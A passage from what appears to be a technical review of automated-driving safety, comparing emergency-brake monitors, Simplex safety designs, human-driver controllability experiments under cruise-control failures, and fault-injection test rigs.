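|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | – | 66% | 40% |
| Driver and command check | – | 52% | 45% |
| Driver, check and shared-input brake | 20% | 43% | 51% |
| Driver, check and independent-input brake | 83% | 93% | 100% |
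| Shared-input brake alone | 19% | – | 19% |
| Independent-input brake alone | 100% | – | 100% |

(For the driver alone, the published shares of collisions, lane departures and prevented accidents add up to only 92%. A forward collision rate of 59.17% instead of the printed 51.17% would fix the sum and match a whole number of runs, so the 40% is probably right.)

With the same thresholds, the brake prevented every accident when it had an independent input and fewer than one in five when it had a shared one. The shared-input brake acted in 23 of the 120 runs and 23 accidents were prevented, so its problem was that it seldom came on, as expected from the arithmetic above, rather than that it braked too weakly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, likewise found in simulation that giving the emergency brake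 an independent camera prevented more crashes, but not all.

The perfect score needs some caution because the thresholds are very generous. They depend on the car's own speed and treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. At 50 mph behind a car doing 30 mph, the brake goes to 90% force at a gap of 53 m, although slowing at 0.8 m/s² would be enough. Braking this early would probably prevent nearly all collisions, but it would probably also happen often when nothing is wrong.

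Chen and colleagues don't report fault-free runs with the brake switched on, so the rate of needless interventions is unknown. Their other figures suggest it would be high in at least one situation. When another car cut in, the time to collision fell to 2.3 seconds without any fault. That is below the first threshold at any speed above 20 mph, yet 19 of those 20 runs ended without an accident. None of the six situations puts a car behind the test car, so the simulation could not show rear-end collisions caused by sudden braking. openpilot's own braking may also pose this risk. In a fault-free run behind a car holding 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 seconds.

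With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the simulated driver alone prevented 40% of the accidents. Slow reactions explain only some of the remaining accidents. When Chen and colleagues shortened the reaction time to 1 second, the driver still prevented only 53%, and at 3.5 seconds the driver prevented 42%.

The lack of a cue seems to be the bigger limit. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver never braked in a third of the runs, much as openpilot in 2018 gave no alert before many of its hazards. With the independent-input brake switched on, the driver braked in 93% of runs. This may be because the collision warning used the same independent sensor as the brake and so alerted the driver too. If so, the score for the brake alone understates the benefit of an independent input.

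With the driver, the check and the shared-input brake all on, prevention fell only from 51% on a dry road to 43% on a road with a quarter of the normal grip. Poor grip weakens braking, so it makes no difference in runs where nothing brakes. But for curvature faults, the same loss of grip cut prevention from 47% to 18%.

### When the brake and the driver conflict

With mixed faults, adding safeguards to the driver made the outcome worse.

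| Switched on | Emergency brake acted | Driver braked | Driver steered | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | – | 64% | 33% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | – | 59% | 33% | 38% |
| Driver, check and shared-input brake | 13% | 81% | 73% | 50% |
| Driver, check and independent-input brake | 42% | 37% | 13% | 52% |

Chen and colleagues explain the fall from 69% to between 50% and 52% by the emergency brake's priority over the driver. Most accidents after a mixed fault are lane departures, which the driver can prevent by steering. But the brake overrides the driver whenever it acts, and braking in a straight line doesn't bring a drifting car back into its lane. The last row fits this explanation, since the driver steered in only 13% of those runs, compared with 33% when the driver was the only safeguard.

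The rest of the table fits less well. Prevention was lowest, at 38%, with the driver and the command check but no emergency brake. Adding either brake raised it. The shared-input brake acted in only 15 runs, but prevention succeeded in 23 fewer runs than with the driver alone, so the brake could not account for the whole loss even if it made prevention fail in all 15.

So either something about the command check matters or the runs differed in some other way. The check may also have limited the simulated driver's braking to 3.5 m/s². That would be an artefact of the simulation, because in a real car openpilot's limits apply to its own commands and not to the driver's pedal. But the check did not seem to make the driver less effective against distance faults, where the driver prevented 45% of accidents with the check and 40% without it. Chen and colleagues never ran the check alone, which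 would have been the obvious way to find out. If the repeats were nearly identical, the fall from 69% to 38% means that about four of the 12 combinations changed outcome.

The order of priority differs from that in a car built to the usual rules. Under Regulation 152 of the UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, drivers of cars and vans can override emergency braking at any time through a conscious action such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. A national standard posted by ICAT (2026), an Indian vehicle testing centre, has the same provision. comma.ai's *Safety* applies the same principle to cruise control by requiring that the driver can always take back control.

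In such a car, the driver's steering back into the lane would take priority, which would largely remove the conflict seen in the simulation. But a driver who swerves in panic might then cancel braking that would have prevented the crash. A useful next experiment would be to run the same mixed faults with both orders of priority.

The emergency brake also prevented some lane departures, which it was not designed to do. Curvature faults caused only lane departures, and the independent-input brake alone prevented 41% of them. The car was accelerating towards the one ahead as it drifted, so the brake stopped it before it left the lane. All six situations had a car in front, and the brake would not have prevented these departures on an empty road.

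### A learned fallback that left the lane

Chen and colleagues also tested a monitor that takes over the driving. It is a small neural network trained on fault-free runs. It predicts the right throttle and steering from the last 0.2 seconds of the car's speed, the gap, the lane lines and earlier commands. They gave it clean data, as if from an independent sensor.

The fallback doesn't take over at the first disagreement. At every control cycle, 100 times a second, the program compares the fallback's command with openpilot's and updates a running total S:

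S_new = max(0, S + δ − b)

Here δ is the size of the disagreement and b is an allowance for normal differences. If the disagreement stays below b, the total stays at zero. If it stays above b, the total grows until it exceeds a threshold and the fallback takes control. To use invented values, if the disagreement is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the total grows by 0.2 per cycle and exceeds a threshold of 1 after six cycles, or 0.06 seconds. openpilot gets control back once the disagreement is below b again.

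After distance faults, the fallback cut forward collisions by 98%, from 99 runs to 2. But lane departures and side collisions rose from 21 runs to 79, because the fallback also took over the steering and kept to the lane poorly. Overall it prevented 32.5% of accidents, fewer than the driver alone did. With mixed faults it prevented 23%.

The fallback was unsafe even though its independent input gave it correct data. A monitor that only brakes leaves steering to openpilot, and the distance fault had not affected steering. The fallback replaced both the speed and steering commands, so an untested component took over steering that still worked. Chen and colleagues describe the fallback as a basic model and expect a better one to perform better, so the result does not show that learned fallbacks in general are unsafe.

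### Perception Simplex: a check that engineers can analyse

The 100% result for the independent-input brake comes from 120 runs and doesn't guarantee anything about situations outside them. A different approach is to build the monitor from parts simple enough to prove correct. Engineers have long used a design called Simplex, which pairs a capable controller that they can't verify with a simple one that they can, and switches to the simple one when safety requires it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to obstacle detection.

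Baidu's Apollo 5.0 drives the car, while a short separate program checks lidar points for anything that rises from the road. On a flat road, successive beams in a vertical column land further away, and the line from one point to the next is level. When the beams hit the back of a car, the next point is higher instead of further away, so the line becomes steeper. The program marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't identify the obstacle, because avoiding a collision doesn't depend on what the obstacle is.

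This is geometry, so engineers can calculate how tall an object must be at a given distance for the beams to be sure of finding it. The required height grows with distance because the beams spread out. That gives a distance D within which the program always detects an obstacle of a chosen height, and D in turn gives a safe speed. A car travelling at v covers vL during the processing delay L and v²/2a while braking at a rate a. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives

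v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues get a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 40 mph, for an obstacle 0.75 m high (about the height of the back of a saloon car), with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. This limit implies that D is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would raise the limit.

If the lidar program detects an obstacle that Apollo does not report, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety program brakes. To test this, Bansal and colleagues removed a vehicle from Apollo's output in a simulator. The car started at 5 to 40 m/s, with the vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead in its path. They ran each combination of speed and distance ten times with the fault, ten times with Apollo alone and no fault, and ten times with the brakes fully on from the start, for about 2,400 runs in all.

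Below the speed limit, the runs with the fault had the same outcomes as those with the brakes on from the start, which are the best that braking can achieve. Collisions could still happen when an obstacle was too close. For example, a car doing 15 m/s that needs 15 m to stop can't avoid hitting an obstacle 10 m ahead by braking, whatever monitor it has. Above the limit, the runs with the fault ended in more collisions than those with immediate braking, though many still ended in a safe stop. The safety program did not enforce the limit in these tests, so that runs above and below it could be compared.

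Bansal and colleagues also checked the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded on real roads. According to an automatic comparison, the program properly detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split into two. By their count the program missed no obstacles, but the people who built the system judged those 163 cases themselves.

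The formula's delay of 0.01 seconds looks optimistic, since the safety program's measured worst case was about 0.048 seconds. Using the measured delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s (about 39 mph). Weather lowers it much more. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a clear-air range of 100 m, the formula then gives a limit of about 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in dense fog.

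### Giving every design the same fault

Perception Simplex responds to a dangerous miss by abandoning the trip and stopping the car. It can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for one that the car would have passed safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these needless stops by letting the safety program use the driving network's lane detection. The program still triggers emergency braking for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

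Comparing two safety designs in a closed loop is hard because an intervention changes what the network sees next, so designs tested with the same corrupted input are soon dealing with different malfunctions. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by recording the network's actions on a road without obstacles and replaying them on the same road with an obstacle added. The car behaves as if the network had missed the obstacle. Every design receives exactly the same commands, so any difference in outcome comes from the safety mechanism.

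A replayed recording cannot correct its errors as a real network might. For example, a real network that misses a parked car at 50 m may well detect it at 20 m. Replaying is therefore a severe test of the monitor, but it does not measure how long a real miss would last.

The driving network was TransFuser++, which plans a path directly from camera and lidar data. The runs took place in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. Each of the three designs had ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with an obstacle just beside the lane, for 60 runs in total.

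| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: needless stops | Time for completed trips beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety designs prevented every collision. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the unprotected network never hit it, but Perception Simplex still stopped the car in nine out of ten runs. Adding lane information reduced this to three runs, in which the lane detection indicated that the obstacle stuck out slightly into the car's lane. The completed trips took almost 50% longer than trips without a monitor.

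Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety by themselves, because a design that failed one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof. The runs are better evidence about needless stops, though they cover only one obstacle position, which was chosen to be awkward.

Bansal and colleagues also tested communication in the other direction, with the safety program sending information about the missed obstacle to the planner so that it can choose a new path. TransFuser++ cannot accept this information, so they used a different simulator and planner. In that setup, the car completed its route instead of stopping in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner happened to change lane before the car reached the braking zone. No system has yet run with both kinds of communication.

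### The assumptions behind the proof

Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor that uses the network's output keeps the advantage of an independent input if lane detection and obstacle detection fail independently. If only obstacle detection fails, the lane information is still correct and the safety program brakes as before.

The picture changes when both fail. Let f1 be the chance that a lane-detection fault leads to a dangerous action by itself, f2 the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f3 the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety program. The chance of a dangerous action is then

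- f1 with Perception Simplex
- f1 + f2f3(1 − f1) with Synergistic Simplex
- f1 + f2(1 − f1) with no safety program

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because neither design guarantees anything once lane detection has failed. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, as it would be with faulty brakes.

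How often both fail together therefore matters most, and the independence condition is doubtful for a single network that does both jobs. Neither output feeds into the other, so the condition holds in that sense. But in openpilot, for example, the separate estimates all depend on one large block of weights. A corrupted weight in that block could remove the car ahead from the network's output and shift the lane lines at the same time. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety program must not use any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both. Shared layers come close to breaking that rule. The replayed actions could not test for such a joint failure, since they left lane detection intact.

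The proof also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles stand still. The guarantee can still hold behind a moving vehicle, because a car that can always stop before reaching that vehicle's present position is safe even if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantee applies to motorways with separated carriageways seems too optimistic, because the 2022 system's limit was 40 mph and a car that cuts in can appear well inside the stopping distance at any speed.

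The faults in these tests were also narrower than those in the openpilot experiments. Both teams made the network miss an obstacle completely, whereas Chen and colleagues made it report one too far away. Perception Simplex should also handle that kind of distance error, though nobody has yet injected one to confirm it. In their check on recorded scenes, Bansal and colleagues allowed a reported distance to be too long by at most 10 cm plus 5%. For a car 20 m ahead, that is 1.1 m, so if the network reported the car at 58 m, it would count as missed and the brakes would come on.

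Perception Simplex would not protect against a fault that occurs after the detection stage. It withdraws its override when Apollo reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits that obstacle. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately because hitting a deer that jumps into the road, for example, may be safer than the alternatives, and the safety program can't judge whether it is. As a result, the program would not correct a throttle stuck open as long as the network still detected the car ahead.

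## Experiments with human drivers when speed control fails

At Level 2, the driver has to handle any malfunction that the other layers miss, such as the stuck throttle that Perception Simplex would ignore. Chen and colleagues simulated this driver, but other researchers have tested real drivers by making the cruise control fail, often without warning them, and counting the crashes.

### Controllability and the risk classes of ISO 26262

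Controllability is the likelihood that the driver, or someone else on the road, can avoid harm once a malfunction has begun. *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, by Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, describes how ISO 26262 combines it with two other ratings. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could get hurt, and exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. A malfunction is rated C0 for controllability if practically everyone can avoid harm, C1 if at least 99% of drivers can, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can.

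The ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest development requirements. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If engineers rate a failure to brake on a motorway S3 and E4, the level is D if they choose C3, C if they choose C2 and B if they choose C1, so an optimistic guess about drivers relaxes the requirements for the cruise control.

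Supporting an optimistic rating requires testing many drivers. If only 90% of people could cope with a malfunction, all 20 drivers in a test would still cope about one time in eight. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% can cope requires 29 drivers, all of whom must succeed. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% can cope requires 299. Most of the experiments below had between 18 and 50 participants.

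### Weak braking caught out more drivers than no braking

In *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013) compared several malfunctions in one simulator. The 48 participants, aged 25 to 59, did not regularly drive with adaptive cruise control. They sat in a Volvo cabin on a moving platform and drove on a rural highway with a limit of 110 km/h. A malfunction began when the car was following another with a headway time of 2 seconds, was in the middle of its lane and had been driven for more than five minutes.

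The tool injected faults into the desired acceleration, just before the controller converted it into throttle and brake commands. To cause unwanted acceleration, it replaced this value with a constant 0.1 g (about 1 m/s²). To remove braking, it cut off all negative values, and to weaken braking, it scaled the value down. In the two braking cases, the car ahead braked at 0.4 g to a stop. Each participant experienced two malfunctions, each after a fault-free run of the same situation. The participants did not know beforehand that the system would fail, and it gave no warning when it did.

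| Malfunction | Time to a crash if the driver does nothing | Changed lane | Slowed down | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted acceleration | 10 s | 14 | 7 | 0 of 21 |
| No braking | just over 5 s | 16 | 3 | 3 of 22 |
| Weak braking | 8 to 9 s | 10 | 2 | 9 of 21 |

The table leaves out five braking runs in which the driver was already about to change lane. It also leaves out three drivers who reacted to the unwanted acceleration by braking or steering so hard that they lost control and a safety mechanism stopped the simulator. On a real road they might well have crashed. If they count as failures, 87.5% of drivers coped, which puts the malfunction in C3. Even if they are excluded, 21 successes out of 21 are compatible with a true rate of 87%.

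Weak braking led to three times as many collisions as no braking, although drivers had about three seconds longer to react. Nilsson and colleagues think drivers felt the car slowing, assumed the cruise control was dealing with the situation, and realised too late that it wasn't braking hard enough. With so few drivers, a difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, so the result needs repeating.

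The collisions after weak braking were much milder, with an average impact speed of 36 km/h, compared with 82 km/h without braking. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision without braking released about five times as much energy. Multiplied by the share of drivers who collided, the average energy per driver was about 1.7 times as high without braking. This estimate rests on only three severe crashes, but it shows that the ranking of the two failures depends on whether one counts collisions or crash energy.

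It may also explain an apparent contradiction between the 2013 experiment and a later one. In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) tested complete, severe and moderate braking failures on 36 drivers in a moving-base simulator, and concluded that drivers handle complete failures worse than partial ones. In the 2013 experiment, drivers also came closer to the car ahead when there was no braking at all, measured by minimum time to collision and minimum headway time, but they had fewer collisions than with partial braking. Strand and colleagues also found that drivers performed worse when the car steered itself too.

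The two results favor different designs for a controller that has detected an error. Drivers are more likely to notice the failure if the controller stops braking altogether, but continuing to brake as hard as it can gives them more time and makes any crash less severe. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that it would be safest to keep braking and tell the driver about the failure. That requires the car to detect the failure, which a controller acting on a false reading of 58 m has not done. Such a controller may well brake a little, but too late or too gently, so the 43% crash rate after weak braking is probably a better guide to the effect of a camera's distance errors than the 14% rate after no braking.

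### Earlier failures in simulators and on a test track

Other experiments on missing braking had worse results. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) describe one they ran with McCaulder in the Southampton Driving Simulator. Participants followed another car with cruise control on until, at a preset point, the system failed to detect that the car ahead was braking. One third of the participants hit it. Nilsson and colleagues cite the same experiment as a case of unwanted acceleration. Young and Stanton's description seems more reliable because they helped run the experiment, but the disagreement is a reason not to use the one-third crash rate as evidence about either malfunction in particular. Nilsson and colleagues also cite a 2006 simulator study by Park and others, in which 30% of drivers crashed when the cruise control did not slow the car at all.

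Unwanted acceleration looks easier to handle, partly because the acceleration in the experiments was gentle. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) tested 18 experienced drivers in a real car on a test track. When the cruise control failed to recognise the car ahead, every driver avoided a collision. But according to Nilsson and colleagues, the drivers responded, on average, only when the headway time had fallen from the 2.4 seconds the system had been keeping to 0.6 seconds. If the car in front had braked hard at that moment, a driver braking equally hard would have had to start within 0.6 seconds to avoid hitting it.

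The time a driver has also depends on where the fault begins. The drivers in the 2013 simulator started with a gap of about 61 m and an acceleration of 1 m/s², which gave them 10 seconds. In the running example, an acceleration of 2 m/s² leaves only 1.85 seconds. The absence of collisions after unwanted acceleration in the simulator is therefore not evidence that drivers could avoid one in the running example.

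### Unwanted braking calls for an unfamiliar response

When a car brakes for no reason, a vehicle behind may hit it, so the driver has to press the accelerator. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested whether people do this. In a moving simulator, 32 drivers travelled along a country road at up to 100 km/h with speed control and steering automated. When a car ahead moved into a turning lane, the emergency braking system misclassified it as an obstacle in the driver's own path, sounded a collision warning and braked at 5 m/s² to a standstill. A lorry was following, and the participants had passed it shortly before so that they would know it was there.

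| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the foot | 9 |

Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet, based on real owner's manuals, that explained how to override the brake. They did no better than the rest. The seven who pressed the accelerator took 1.9 seconds on average, during which a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 34 km/h. Five of the seven hesitated over the pedal.

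Paula and colleagues counted pedal movements rather than collisions, so their finding that 78% of drivers failed to override the brake doesn't mean that 78% would have had an accident. The lorry driver might have stopped in time, which also counts towards controllability. Pressing the accelerator may not have been the obvious choice, since the warning signalled a collision ahead and drivers had a second or two to decide whether to believe it. Such a warning helps when the car fails to brake, but it also makes a false emergency stop more convincing.

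Testing drivers with a cruise control that brakes for a nonexistent car would be a different experiment, because the system might brake more gently than 5 m/s² and give no collision warning. Drivers could find the braking easier to override, or could be slower to notice it.

### Long use without trouble

Drivers in these experiments had used the system for minutes, whereas owners use it for months, and a long period without failures changes what they expect. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with a total of 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of reliable automation, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

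These drivers crashed even though reminders to supervise the car had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that monitors drivers for distraction, like comma.ai's, would not have detected any.

In a 1995 experiment, Lena Nilsson told ten drivers that their cruise control would not react to stationary vehicles, but five of them still drove into a stationary queue. Young and Stanton report that she blamed the drivers' expectations of the system rather than workload or drowsiness.

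The evidence on trust is less consistent. On the test track in 2018, only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. But *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' understanding of the system affected how they reacted to a failure, while their trust in it did not. Rudin-Brown and Parker's drivers trusted the cruise control more after using it, and the simulated failure did not lower their trust ratings. Trust questionnaires may be a poor measure of whether drivers expect to have to act.

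### Warnings and displays

None of these experiments ran the same speed malfunction with and without a warning, so it is unknown how much a warning helps. Nilsson and colleagues expected a warning to help, and it probably would if it came early enough, but in real cars it may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of steering limits in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left the lane.

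A car that doesn't detect its own failure can't warn the driver, but it can show the driver what it perceives. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays in a simulator, where 48 drivers each experienced six silent failures. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a parked car pulling out. Drivers saw the road either without additions, with boxes around detected objects, with the car's planned path, or with both. In the failures, the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both.

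The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The researchers' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. The researchers tested four displays by day and by night, with only about six drivers for each combination, so small differences between displays are unreliable.

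This approach suits failures in which the network misses the car ahead, because the driver can see that the car's box is missing. A distance error would be much harder to spot. If the network places a car at 58 m instead of 20 m, the car still has its box, and the driver could notice the error only from a planned path that doesn't include slowing down.

### How long a fault can last before nobody can correct it

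A simulation can establish how much time there is before anyone recruits participants. In 2017 Juez Uriagereka and colleagues did this for a small automated car taking a bend at a city junction at no more than 45 km/h. They first recorded a fault-free run. Then they repeated the drive with faults of different durations and looked for the longest one that kept the car in its lane, without the steering reaching its limit. The lane was 2.5 m wide and the car 1.19 m, so the car could stray by

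(2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 m

The car could tolerate a permanent fault in its satellite positioning for 177 milliseconds. The paper also gives worst cases of 625 and 645 milliseconds for the positioning and steering signals, which seem inconsistent with the 177. All three are shorter than the time a driver needs to brake even when expecting to, which is about 0.7 seconds according to Paula and colleagues' review of the literature. A driver therefore can't be the safeguard here, and no experiment is needed to establish that.

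The experiment involved no human drivers and tested only steering, but the same method works for speed. In Nilsson and colleagues' case without braking, the gap is about 61 m and the car ahead needs 119 m to stop from 110 km/h, so the driver behind has 180 m in which to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 67 m, which leaves 113 m, or 3.7 seconds at 110 km/h, before the driver must brake. If the driver does nothing, the cars collide after about 5.6 seconds. A driver who notices the problem between 3.7 and 5.6 seconds can no longer stop in time, but may still be able to steer into the next lane.

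This probably explains some of the lane changes in the table, but it can't explain all of them. Two thirds of the drivers who coped with unwanted acceleration also changed lane, and they could have braked until about 10 seconds after the fault began. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that drivers with cruise control on still regard steering as their own job and braking as the car's. The next lane was usually free in their simulator, since a faster car came past only every two minutes or so. Changing lane instead of braking could be much more dangerous in dense traffic.

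### The fixed delay of a simulated driver

Chen and colleagues' delay of 2.5 seconds is a reasonable average. In their review, Paula and colleagues put surprised drivers' braking reaction times at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and cite an experiment in which automation added another 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, for a total of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives an average of 2.72 seconds across published studies.

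That average is of limited use because mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. As Wang and colleagues note, most research on takeovers starts with a request from the car, so many of these times were measured from an alarm that a silent failure doesn't provide.

A simulation that gives every driver the same delay leaves out the effects of this spread. For example, if half of all drivers react in 1 second and the other half in 4, the average delay is 2.5 seconds. A simulated driver with that delay always crashes when a malfunction leaves 2 seconds to react and never crashes when it leaves 3. In both cases, half of the real drivers would crash.

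Reaction time also depends on the malfunction. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures*, found in a simulator that drivers braked sooner in more critical situations, and later with adaptive cruise control than without it. They explain this with looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view. For a car of width W at distance d and closing speed v, its apparent width grows at roughly

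Wv / d² radians per second

Two seconds after braking failed in the 2013 experiment, the image of a 1.8 m wide car ahead would have been growing at 0.28 degrees per second, compared with only 0.06 two seconds into the unwanted acceleration. In one of the 2019 models, drivers react when this growth, called looming, differs from what a working cruise control would produce. In another, monitoring makes drivers less alert, so the same signal has less effect. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) also found looming important in models based on a simulator experiment and on recorded crashes and near-crashes.

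Drivers can take a very long time to react when there is little looming. In a fourth case, Nilsson and colleagues made the cruise control follow the car ahead beyond the speed limit, up to 150 km/h, at an unchanged headway time. Of the 22 drivers whose runs counted, eight did not react within 30 seconds. The other 14 took an average of 15.4 seconds to react after passing 110 km/h.

Chen and colleagues' simulated driver is in some ways too pessimistic. Rudin-Brown and Parker's drivers intervened at a headway time of 0.6 seconds, which is 13 m at 50 mph, whereas the simulated driver lets a steadily shrinking gap fall below a car length. Real drivers also escaped by changing lane, which the simulated driver never does. But the simulated driver always responds to its cues, while more than a quarter of the drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* looked at an obstacle and still hit it. These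 errors have opposite effects, and nobody has shown that they cancel out. The simulated driver prevented 40% of accidents after distance faults, but that figure depends on its set of rules, and varying the delay does not test the other assumptions.

### What the experiments leave out

People who take part in a driving experiment expect something to happen, and researchers sometimes tell them what to expect. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the researchers told participants that the automation might misdetect objects and that they would need to intervene. The automation then failed silently in every automated drive. This design suits a study of how people exercise control, but it would overestimate how well an unsuspecting owner reacts.

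Drivers are also less surprised by a failure after they have experienced one. Wang and colleagues' participants went through six, and must have been expecting the last few. Nilsson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study and varied the order of the malfunctions to compare them fairly, but half of their runs were still the participant's second failure, and so less of a surprise.

Drivers are in no danger in a simulator, which could distort the results in either direction. Some may watch the road less carefully, while others may swerve more readily than they would on a real motorway. The platform in the 2013 experiment could move less than 30 cm in any direction, so the researchers had to scale down sustained accelerations, and drivers may have felt the fault less than in a car. The researchers also disabled the accelerator pedal, which may have made drivers feel less responsible for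 their speed. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator and on the road with 26 drivers, but only in non-critical situations, so even perfect agreement between the two would not show that drivers react to emergencies in a simulator as they would on the road.

Tests in real cars restore some of the danger that simulators lack. University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes test drives in which people pass a roadside structure several times without incident before a cube-shaped object suddenly flies into their path and triggers the emergency brake. The university also tests false activations this way. But it would be unsafe to let a third of the participants hit a real car at motorway speed, so the most serious malfunctions are still tested in simulators.

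The participants were not typical either, averaging 29 years old in Paula and colleagues' study and 28 in Wang and colleagues'. Paula and colleagues excluded people aged 55 and over because they react more slowly. Their figures are useful to a court that wants to know what an alert driver could have done, but a controllability rating has to cover the people who buy the car. Since each person can be surprised only once, supporting a C1 rating for a single malfunction would take 299 new drivers, all of whom would have to pass.

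## Test rigs, real cars, official tests and road records

A carmaker can start injecting faults without a car or a test driver. In model-in-the-loop testing, the speed controller runs as a mathematical model on an ordinary computer, connected to a model of the road. *Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from the industry standards association ASAM, describes how a test tool overwrites a signal in the road model, at the controller's input or inside the controller. The tool can try hundreds of faults a minute with perfectly repeatable results, while mistakes are still cheap to correct.

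### A cruise control that loses its distance signal

The one requirement in ASAM's adaptive cruise control example is that a sudden failure of the distance sensor must not make the car brake hard. The tester works out from the sensor's electrical behaviour that, after such a failure, the controller would probably receive either 0 or NaN ("not a number", which software uses for a result with no valid value).

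The car ahead speeds up to 40 km/h in 8 seconds and then holds that speed, with the test car 40 m behind it. Two seconds later, the tool replaces the distance value with 0 or NaN. The run continues for 5 more seconds. A program then checks the recorded acceleration, and the controller passes if there was no braking beyond the legal threshold.

The pass criterion covers only unwanted braking, and NaN could easily cause the opposite malfunction. In most programming languages, a comparison such as "is the distance less than 30 m?" comes out false when the distance is NaN. A controller that uses such a rule to decide when to brake would not slow down, and might accelerate toward its set speed. If the set speed is 80 km/h and the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the remaining 5 seconds, the gap shrinks from 40 to 15 m. The car then passes the test even though it is closing at 10 m/s and is 1.5 seconds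 from a crash. The tool already records the gap and both speeds, so adding a limit on time to collision would take very little work.

Software can also easily reject both injected values, since neither is a plausible distance to a car being followed. The false 58 m in the running example would pass any such check. ASAM itself points out that a model can't reproduce a sensor's failure, only the effect the tester expects that failure to have. ASAM considers this good enough during development but not for validating a finished system.

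### FaultGene: real hardware and machine-written tests

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. The driving software runs on the kind of computer a car might carry, while a simulator supplies the camera images and computes the car's motion. This can expose timing and scheduling problems that a desktop simulation misses.

*FaultGene*, published in October 2026, uses a rig of this type. A workstation running CARLA sends three or six camera streams, at ten pictures a second, to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson returns 100 control commands a second. The researchers estimate that the hardware costs under $5,000, about a tenth of the price of a test car. They can delay pictures, flip bits, or give the software a wrong position or angle for a camera, as if the camera had been knocked out of alignment.

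FaultGene uses a language model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to write a test for each fault. The model receives a short program that describes an ordinary traffic scene, along with the fault's type, its severity and the condition that starts it, and writes a new program that contains the fault. During development, the researchers ran each program on the rig, and a second model compared a video of the run with a hand-built test. Incorrect programs went back for correction. The researchers trained the language model on 600 corrected examples and tested it on 200 new combinations of scene and fault.

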